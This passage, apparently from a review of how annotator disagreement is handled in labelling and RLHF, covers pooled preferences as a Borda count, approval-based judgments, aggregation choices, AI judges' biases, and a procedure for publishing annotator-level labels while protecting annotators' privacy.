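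The choice of annotators also matters. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Switching groups did not change a ranking of the dataset's six chat models, because the reversals largely cancelled out, but Jha calculates that it would change a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. Jha expects the switch to affect reward models too, because they learn from individual comparisons instead of averages, but did not test this.

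### Pooled preferences as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model has no information about, such as differences between annotators. They proved that when hidden context is present, the pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

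The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. In practice, developers have limited data and their chat model determines which answers get compared, so the result only approximates what happens.

A Borda count can pick a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins the majority vote, but B wins a Borda count that gives two points for each first place and one for each second, with 140 points per 100 people to A's 120.

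| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A. With equal starting probabilities and a penalty of 0.1, the trained model would give B about 95% of the time. Pooling therefore doesn't always favour the majority. Here it favours B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which 40% of people strongly dislike. This result depends on including C, because A would have won if the developer had compared only A and B.

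The 60% could also win by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.50, leaving A ahead with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Other voting rules wouldn't remove that incentive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting rules that computers learn from data, cites a classic theorem that covers every deterministic rule under which any of three or more options can win. Under such a rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting unless one voter decides everything. An annotator who sees one pair at a time and knows nothing about the others' choices would find it hard to gain this way, but an organised group might succeed.

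Pooling also ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 20% of users gain 10 points of benefit from the information and 80% lose 1 point because it wastes their time, the average gain is 1.2 points, yet 80% of users choose the answer without it.

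Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Developers could ask people to rate how much an answer matters to them, but the researchers point out that favouring those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Using the low end of each range predicted by the new kind of model reduced this to 13.4%, but also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

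Judging by the low end gives objectors more weight, much as a filter that blocks a comment on a single vote does. However, the hidden difference in this test was which question annotators answered, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect a small group of annotators with their own standard.

### Answers that most people would have accepted

Making people choose between two answers produces a winner even when they would be happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore let people approve as many answers as they liked. They recruited 20 Malaysians and wrote 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three chat models each answered every prompt, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not.

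For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of two or more participants, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that a majority accepted. The researchers give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was not formed until 1963. Either date can be right, depending on what the person asking means.

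The participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 79% figure therefore can't show that the discarded answers reflected distinct cultural views. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, but Chua and colleagues give only a few examples.

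The study was small, and the researchers didn't train a reward model. If people had no preference between two acceptable answers, their forced choices would split almost evenly, and the trained model would keep giving both. But if most people slightly preferred one answer, the model would stop giving the other, because a comparison can't record that both were acceptable.

These answers also had majority approval, so losing them is a different problem from losing minority judgments. An answer that only one of the three participants accepted would fail under either method. Approval ratings could still help a dissenter like E, who could mark both answers unacceptable instead of having to choose the less offensive one.

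### Training on different people and different rules

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models, varying both whose ratings they used and how they combined them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person used a five-point scale to rate five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

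The researchers then trained seven open models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the same models before this training.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
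| Kept one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than a majority vote did, which Ali and colleagues take as a sign that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as many ratings to train on, and they don't report correcting for this. The method that required full agreement probably did badly because it had fewer ratings to train on, since raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

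Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both leave one rating per answer. It worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the benefit probably came from a more precise combined rating rather than from preserving each person's view. When three people choose three different points on the scale, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This may explain why the majority vote did hardly better than one person's rating.

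The rating scale mattered less. Training on all five points reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for a simple yes or no. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging points and dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version, which also left it with less data.

To test how the choice of raters affects a model, they trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. The difference between training on women's and men's ratings is about half the difference between averaging and majority voting.

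Like the group gaps in the audits described earlier, these effects are consistent but small compared with the variation within each group. Ali and colleagues found that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. They report this as men rating answers 18% less toxic, but the figure comes from an odds ratio and doesn't measure how far apart the ratings were.

All of the training results depend on GPT-4o-mini to judge toxicity. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers, but it applies one standard to everyone. The experiment therefore shows that the method of combining ratings changes how a model behaves, but not whether people in the minority would find the new behaviour any better.

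### When the majority should decide

Whether a majority should settle a comparison depends on why the developer is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative group of the public.

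| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | Should the majority label decide? | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Usually | Whether the chatbot sounds excited or neutral |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No, use the share who hold each view | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive |
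| Authority | A random, representative group | Often, but this needs a moral argument | Whether to take a position on a political controversy |

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an RLHF project from 2022, fits the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were training the model to follow their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If that is the aim, an annotator who consistently departs from the designers' standard is making mistakes, and outvoting them is reasonable. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence.

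Projects run into problems when they mix the roles. It makes little sense to recruit a representative sample to learn what a community finds offensive and then remove the people who disagree with the designers. Vague instructions can also mix the roles. If annotators don't know whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the public's, some will do each, and the reward model will combine answers to different questions. Coyne also warns that companies that advertise public input but keep control may appear to have passed on responsibility that is still theirs.

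Majority rule is hardest to justify in the authority role. It is a normal way to settle a dispute, and those who lose can accept it more easily if they expect to win on other issues. But E loses every vote about national stereotypes. A group in that position has a stronger complaint than one that loses occasionally, and Coyne suggests that developers may need to give such groups extra weight.

Coyne also places Gordon and colleagues' jury learning under authority. This fits awkwardly with Coyne's conditions, under which annotators gain authority by being a random or representative group, not a hand-picked jury.

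Even with a representative sample, the developer has to decide how many people must object to a joke before the chatbot avoids it. Coyne recommends collecting separate training data for separate qualities, such as style and factual accuracy, each with its own kind of annotator. That costs more, and Coyne acknowledges that it doesn't settle how much weight each quality should get when they conflict.

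Gârbacea would avoid many of these votes by training models to adapt to each user. This works well for matters such as length or formality, where one person's choice doesn't harm anyone else. Gârbacea cites a benchmark of personalised tasks on which adapted models did 15 to 30% better than ordinary ones. But a user who enjoys jokes about a nationality would get more of them, and people of that nationality would have no say in it. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can also trap people in their existing views or help to manipulate them, and proposes limits that apply to every user.

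### AI judges in place of annotators

Developers increasingly have a language model compare the answers, which is much cheaper than paying people. Coyne notes that early studies found chat models trained this way did about as well on benchmarks as those trained on human feedback, or better. But most benchmark questions have one correct answer, so these results are weak evidence about contested judgments.

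AI judges seem to be less consistent and less certain where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with one human annotator at a time and found much lower agreement on texts that divided the humans. The models also agreed less with each other on those texts. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. A developer could use disagreement between models, or a model's uncertainty, to choose which items to send to people.

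Predicting how people's answers will divide is harder. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a finding by Ni and colleagues that language models generally do this poorly across several tasks. One can get a spread of answers from a model by reading off the probabilities it gives each label or by asking it the same question many times. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites a study by Meister and colleagues that found both methods ineffective.

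*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that AI judges also tend to agree with each other more than people do, and warns that developers may lose the diversity of human judgments on subjects such as hate speech. Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right, because five copies of one model that all call a joke harmless amount to a single opinion.

That opinion can also be closer to some people's than to others'. Jha had three open models judge a sample of MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. This may be because developers train such models mainly on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha could not test that. If so, a judge passes on the majority view of an earlier group of annotators to the next chat model.

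The order of the answers had a larger effect. When Jha swapped the two answers, the judges reversed their preference on 24 to 45% of comparisons. The judges were fairly small models, so stronger ones may be more consistent, but showing each pair in both orders is an easy precaution.

An AI judge fits most easily into the first of Coyne's roles, extending the designers' judgment, because the designers can label a sample themselves and check whether the AI agrees. It has no claim to represent the public, but it could apply rules that the public has chosen. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people writes principles that a language model uses to compare answers. Someone like E could then argue for a rule against national stereotypes before training starts, and would have to persuade the rest of the group only once.

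## Releasing each annotator's labels: the case, the risks and how to do it

Audits, noise models and classifiers that predict how individual annotators will label an item all need each person's labels. The dataset maker has these labels, but everyone else can use them only if the dataset maker publishes them.

### Four levels of release

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which dataset makers publish labels. For comment 3 in the table of ten comments, the joke about a nationality's accent, the entries might look like this:

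| What the dataset maker publishes | Entry for comment 3 |
|---|---|
| Aggregated label | Not offensive |
| Label shares | 20% offensive, 80% not offensive |
| Anonymous annotator-level labels | 417: N, 052: N, 880: N, 236: N, 691: O |
| Annotator-level labels with annotator information | The same labels, plus a line about each person, such as "691: aged 35 to 54, university degree" |

The numbers are random codes. Each annotator keeps the same code on every comment, and 691 is E. The information about annotators can also include their expertise, experiences or values. For photographs of moles, whether an annotator is a dermatologist matters more than their age.

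The more detail the dataset maker publishes, the more questions other people can answer.

| Question about the ten comments | Least detailed release that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did most annotators find comment 3 offensive? | Aggregated label |
| Did anyone object to it? | Label shares |
| Which comments would a filter block if one objection were enough? | Label shares |
| Did the same person object to all four jokes? | Annotator-level labels |
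| What is each annotator's kappa with the others? | Annotator-level labels |
| What error rates would Dawid and Skene's model give each annotator? | Annotator-level labels |
| Do older annotators object more often? | Annotator-level labels with annotator information |

The last question couldn't be answered reliably with only five annotators, even from the most detailed release. Label shares also need to be published with the number of annotators, because 20% could mean one person in five or 20 in 100.

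We can count how many tables of votes are consistent with each release. With five annotators and two labels, 16 different sets of votes produce the same majority label for a comment, so the ten aggregated labels are consistent with 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, tables. The label shares reduce this to 625, because any of the five annotators could have been the one who objected to each of the four jokes. The same person objected every time in only five of those 625 tables. Releasing each annotator's labels leaves only the actual table.

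### The case for releasing annotator-level labels

In 2021, Prabhakaran and colleagues made three recommendations to dataset makers:

- Publish annotator-level labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether and how to combine them.
- Publish sociodemographic information about the annotators, where it is possible to do so responsibly.
- Document how you recruited and selected annotators, how you assigned items to them, and what you did to make the pool diverse.

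The main argument for the first recommendation is that anyone with the separate labels can still take a majority vote, but nobody can recover the votes from the result. Dataset makers also can't foresee every use. The sentiment dataset in the 2021 audit came from a 2018 study of age-related bias. Its makers had published the labels along with details about the annotators, so Prabhakaran and colleagues could use it to look for differences by race.

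Anyone who doubts the small gap between the average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37 can also use the separate labels to repeat the audit, leaving out each annotator's own vote.

For some purposes, label shares are enough. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, scored image-recognition models on medical images that several people had labelled. They measured how often a model ranks an image with the condition above one without it. For collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, EfficientNet-b0 scored higher than VGG-16 against majority labels (0.958 to 0.928) but lower against label shares (0.903 to 0.924). By this measure, switching to label shares changed which of four models was best on 4 of the 13 medical tasks in their results. They recommend publishing unaggregated labels, or at least the shares.

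If users choose how to combine the labels, two teams may use different rules, so their scores on the same dataset wouldn't be comparable. A developer could also pick the rule that makes a model look best. Dataset makers can reduce these problems by publishing a standard set of aggregated labels alongside each annotator's labels.

Annotator-level labels also reveal little about people who labelled only a few items. *QuMATL* (2025) reports averages of about 200 labels per annotator in CIFAR-10H (small photographs), 42 in LabelMe (images) and eight in QUBIQ (medical scans). Suppose one comment in ten is a joke about a nationality. Someone who labels 200 comments will see about 20 of them, but someone who labels eight has a 43% chance of seeing none. A dataset maker who wants to learn about annotators' standards should therefore hire fewer people and give each of them more items, although this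 leaves fewer people to represent each group.

### What dataset makers publish now

Prabhakaran and colleagues wrote in 2021 that publishing only aggregated labels was the most common approach. There doesn't seem to be a field-wide count, but several narrower counts support this.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared six Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny, and only two, including their own MuDAS, keep individual labels. Another of the six includes only comments on which all three annotators agreed. Information about annotators is even rarer. *A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) cites a review of 113 computer vision publications, of which five gave any demographic information about annotators.

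Some datasets do link every label to an annotator. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put together eight such public language datasets, with between three and 1,481 annotators each. But in their ethics statement, they name only two of the eight as having information about the annotators' backgrounds.

DICES and PRISM, two datasets of chatbot ratings, are among the most detailed releases. In DICES, each rating comes with the rater's ID code, gender, racial or ethnic group and age group. Among the 350 conversations that also have experts' labels, Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34%. On 30% of the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Users can see which labels change if they choose the experts' labels over the majority's.

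PRISM covers more people, although only one person rated each conversation. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Each rating links to the rater's code and a detailed profile, which includes demographics, opinions about how chatbots should behave and a short description of the person's values.

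Most other public datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers are much less detailed. Kirk and colleagues list missing annotator codes and demographics among the gaps in existing datasets. With HelpSteer2's combined scores, for example, outsiders can't check whether a few prolific annotators shaped the results or whether the same people were outvoted each time.

Information about excluded annotators is the hardest to find. An appendix to *Balancing Quality and Variation* explains why only two of 22 datasets were suitable for its spam-filter tests. For four datasets, the original researchers had identified unreliable annotators, but data about them were unavailable. For three more, they had removed only one person, too few to test a filter. Most of the remaining datasets had no record of which annotators were careless. Without such records, nobody can check whether the people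 a dataset maker removed were spammers or dissenters.

### Could someone identify an annotator?

Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. In their 2023 study of the groups that comments target, Fleisig and colleagues used a dataset without annotator codes. But each rating came with the annotator's answers to questions about race, gender, age, education, politics, religion, parenthood, sexual orientation and online habits. More than 91% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to only one annotator, so the researchers could use the answers in place of the missing codes.

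91% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to only one annotator. The share of annotators with a unique set is somewhat lower, because each shared set covers more than one person. If every shared set belonged to exactly two people, about 83% of annotators would have a unique set.

Someone who is unique among the dataset's 17,000 or so annotators may not be unique among American adults, so a stranger would usually need more information to identify the person behind a row. But a colleague or relative who knows that someone did the work may also know their age, education and number of children. That could be enough to find the person's row and learn their politics, sexual orientation and which comments offended them.

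The risk of identifying an annotator depends on which details the dataset maker publishes. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of tools for anonymising text, explains that an exact birth date is much more revealing than gender, and that living in Rhode Island is more revealing than living in California. Combinations of details matter too. A 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one because fewer people fit that description.

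Anything annotators write themselves adds to the risk. Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM for personal information but acknowledge that privacy risks remain because the conversations can be sensitive. The written reasons annotators give for their labels, which are useful for telling dissent from carelessness, could also identify them.

Lionetti and colleagues argue that the risks are often low in practice. The annotators of medical images are usually professionals who agreed to take part, and their separate labels reveal nothing new about patients' health. If the dataset maker uses random codes and avoids close links to institutions or times, identifying someone takes a lot of prior knowledge and effort. They add the conditions that the terms of release should forbid misuse and that a data-protection assessment should confirm the data are anonymous.

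This is convincing for large pools but less so for small ones. If an article thanks three radiologists by name for labelling its scans, each code must belong to one of those three. Their colleagues may already know enough to tell them apart, and a doctor has good reason to worry about a public record of missed tumours. The argument also concerns labels with random codes, not personal details, so it supports publishing annotator-level labels for medical images but not profiles like those in Fleisig and colleagues' data.

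### Consent, cost and exposure to abuse

People who agree to label comments for pay haven't necessarily agreed to have their individual labels published. The raters in DICES signed a form that covered the collection of detailed demographics, and they could choose "prefer not to answer" for any question. PRISM's participants also gave informed consent. The makers of older datasets may have no way to contact the annotators, so the most they can responsibly publish may be the share of annotators who chose each label.

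Consent is also less meaningful if workers fear that refusing will cost them money or lower their approval rates. Dataset makers should therefore pay people the same whether or not they answer personal questions. They should also explain that they can delete someone's labels from future versions of the dataset, but not from copies that others have already downloaded.

Cost is a weaker objection, because a dataset maker who has collected several labels per item can publish them for almost nothing. The expense is in collecting enough labels to compare groups of annotators. The raters in DICES gave 43,050 ratings to 350 conversations. With three raters per conversation, the same number of ratings would have covered 14,350 conversations. Surveying the annotators is fairly cheap by comparison. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average for the survey and conversations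 together, so 1,500 people would cost less than £16,000 before platform fees.

Exposure to abuse is more serious. Deng and colleagues include the dataset of tweets about immigration and Brexit described earlier, which records which three of its six annotators were Muslim immigrants. Someone who wanted to harass the people who called a tweet hateful would have very few people to consider. Fleisig and colleagues warn that in countries where a group faces serious persecution, it may be unsafe for its members even to identify themselves and label data.

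But without the annotators' backgrounds, nobody could have noticed how differently the immigrants and the other annotators judged some of the tweets. Publishing group totals instead of individual labels wouldn't always hide how each person voted. If all three immigrants called a tweet hateful, the total would reveal all three votes.

A better compromise is to publish the labels openly and give the information about annotators only to researchers who agree to protect it. Where exposure could endanger people, dataset makers shouldn't collect that information.

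### When one annotator has to speak for a group

Readers may also treat one annotator as speaking for a whole group. If E is the only annotator from a certain country, readers can easily take E's objection to a joke as the view of people from that country. Fleisig and colleagues warn that predicting a group's opinions carries a similar risk, because it can make the group's members all seem to agree.

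The best protection against this problem is to recruit several people from each group and publish each person's labels, so that readers can see how much people within a group differ. Publishing less detail, such as only a group average, can make the problem worse by hiding those differences.

Dataset makers can also ask annotators fewer personal questions. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics added little to predictions about individuals, and they point out that collecting more information about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and may violate their privacy. Fleisig and colleagues' model had the same average error, 0.79 points, whether it used the full set of demographics or only each annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem.

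Asking annotators only three questions doesn't guarantee their anonymity. On average, 31 annotators shared each possible combination of answers, but the standard deviation was 142, so a few combinations must have been very common and many probably applied to only a handful of people.

### A procedure for publishing the labels

A dataset maker can keep most of the benefits and reduce the risks with the following steps.

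1. **Get consent first.** Before the work starts, ask annotators whether you may publish their individual labels. Ask separately about their personal details, so that they can agree to one and refuse the other.

2. **Use new random codes.** A worker's ID on a platform such as Mechanical Turk is the same for every project, so publishing it would let people combine that worker's data from several datasets. Andrews and colleagues replaced these IDs with random ones. Simply scrambling each ID with a standard formula is not enough, because anyone with a list of IDs could apply the same formula. Publish how long each label took, which helps to detect careless work, but not the exact date and time.

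3. **Keep personal details broad or separate.** DICES uses three age groups instead of exact ages. Kirk and colleagues let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, then sorted the answers into broader categories. More detailed information can go in a separate file with restricted access. The terms of use should forbid attempts to identify anyone, as PRISM's do.

4. **Set a minimum group size.** Apply it to combinations of traits, not just to each trait. With six age bands, five ethnic groups, five levels of education and a question about parenthood, there are 300 possible combinations, so a pool of 300 annotators would have an average of one person in each. With three age groups and no question about education, the average rises to ten. If a combination is still too rare, merge some categories or withhold a trait.

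5. **Flag careless annotators instead of deleting them.** Add a column that gives the reason, such as "failed two test questions", and leave these people out of the standard aggregated labels. Aroyo and colleagues write that they removed the low-quality raters' annotations, but the published counts for DICES include them. Because those labels were available, other researchers could later test spam filters on them.

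6. **Publish repeated items.** Keep both answers when an annotator labels the same item twice. MuDAS keeps only the first answer to each repeated comment, so users can't check for themselves which judgments were stable.

7. **Document recruitment.** Record who was eligible, how you chose among them and who labelled what. In an early trial, Bazaid and Zubiaga admitted anyone who lived in the right country, and some of those people's labels differed markedly from the others'. They then also required annotators to have been born there and to be citizens. Readers need to know this, because stricter eligibility rules can remove disagreement before the real work starts.

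8. **Publish the aggregation rule with its results.** Include the number of annotators, the threshold, the treatment of ties and, ideally, the code. Flag any test questions that remain in the data.

The minimum group size in step 4 is the hardest to choose. The 2021 audit set a minimum of 50 annotators to avoid unreliable statistics, not to protect privacy. Even the broad categories in DICES allow 30 combinations of race, gender and age for 123 raters, or about four people each on average. In MuDAS, two men and one woman labelled each dialect, so adding gender to the labels would single out the woman in each dialect.

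A high minimum group size also hides the smallest groups, which are the most likely to be outvoted. This is the strongest reason to keep a detailed file for approved researchers as well as a less detailed public one. No minimum protects people completely. If all ten members of a group gave a comment the same label, anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group and labelled the comment can work out that person's label.

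The documentation in step 7 can be partly machine-readable. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics and uses DICES as an example. If more dataset makers filled in such fields, researchers could search for suitable datasets instead of writing to their makers.

DICES also shows why the rule in step 8 matters. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a vote for "unsafe". If a rater clicked "yes" by mistake on 1% of the questions, with each mistake independent, they would mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe. Because Aroyo and colleagues published both the rule and the answers to each question, users can require two "yes" answers instead and see what changes.

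The dataset maker should publish all five annotators' labels for the ten comments, with random codes in place of names, along with any repeated answers, the instructions and the majority labels. With only five annotators, any personal details would probably identify someone, so those should stay private. Readers wouldn't learn who E is, but they could see that one person objected to all four jokes and agreed with everyone else on the other six comments.
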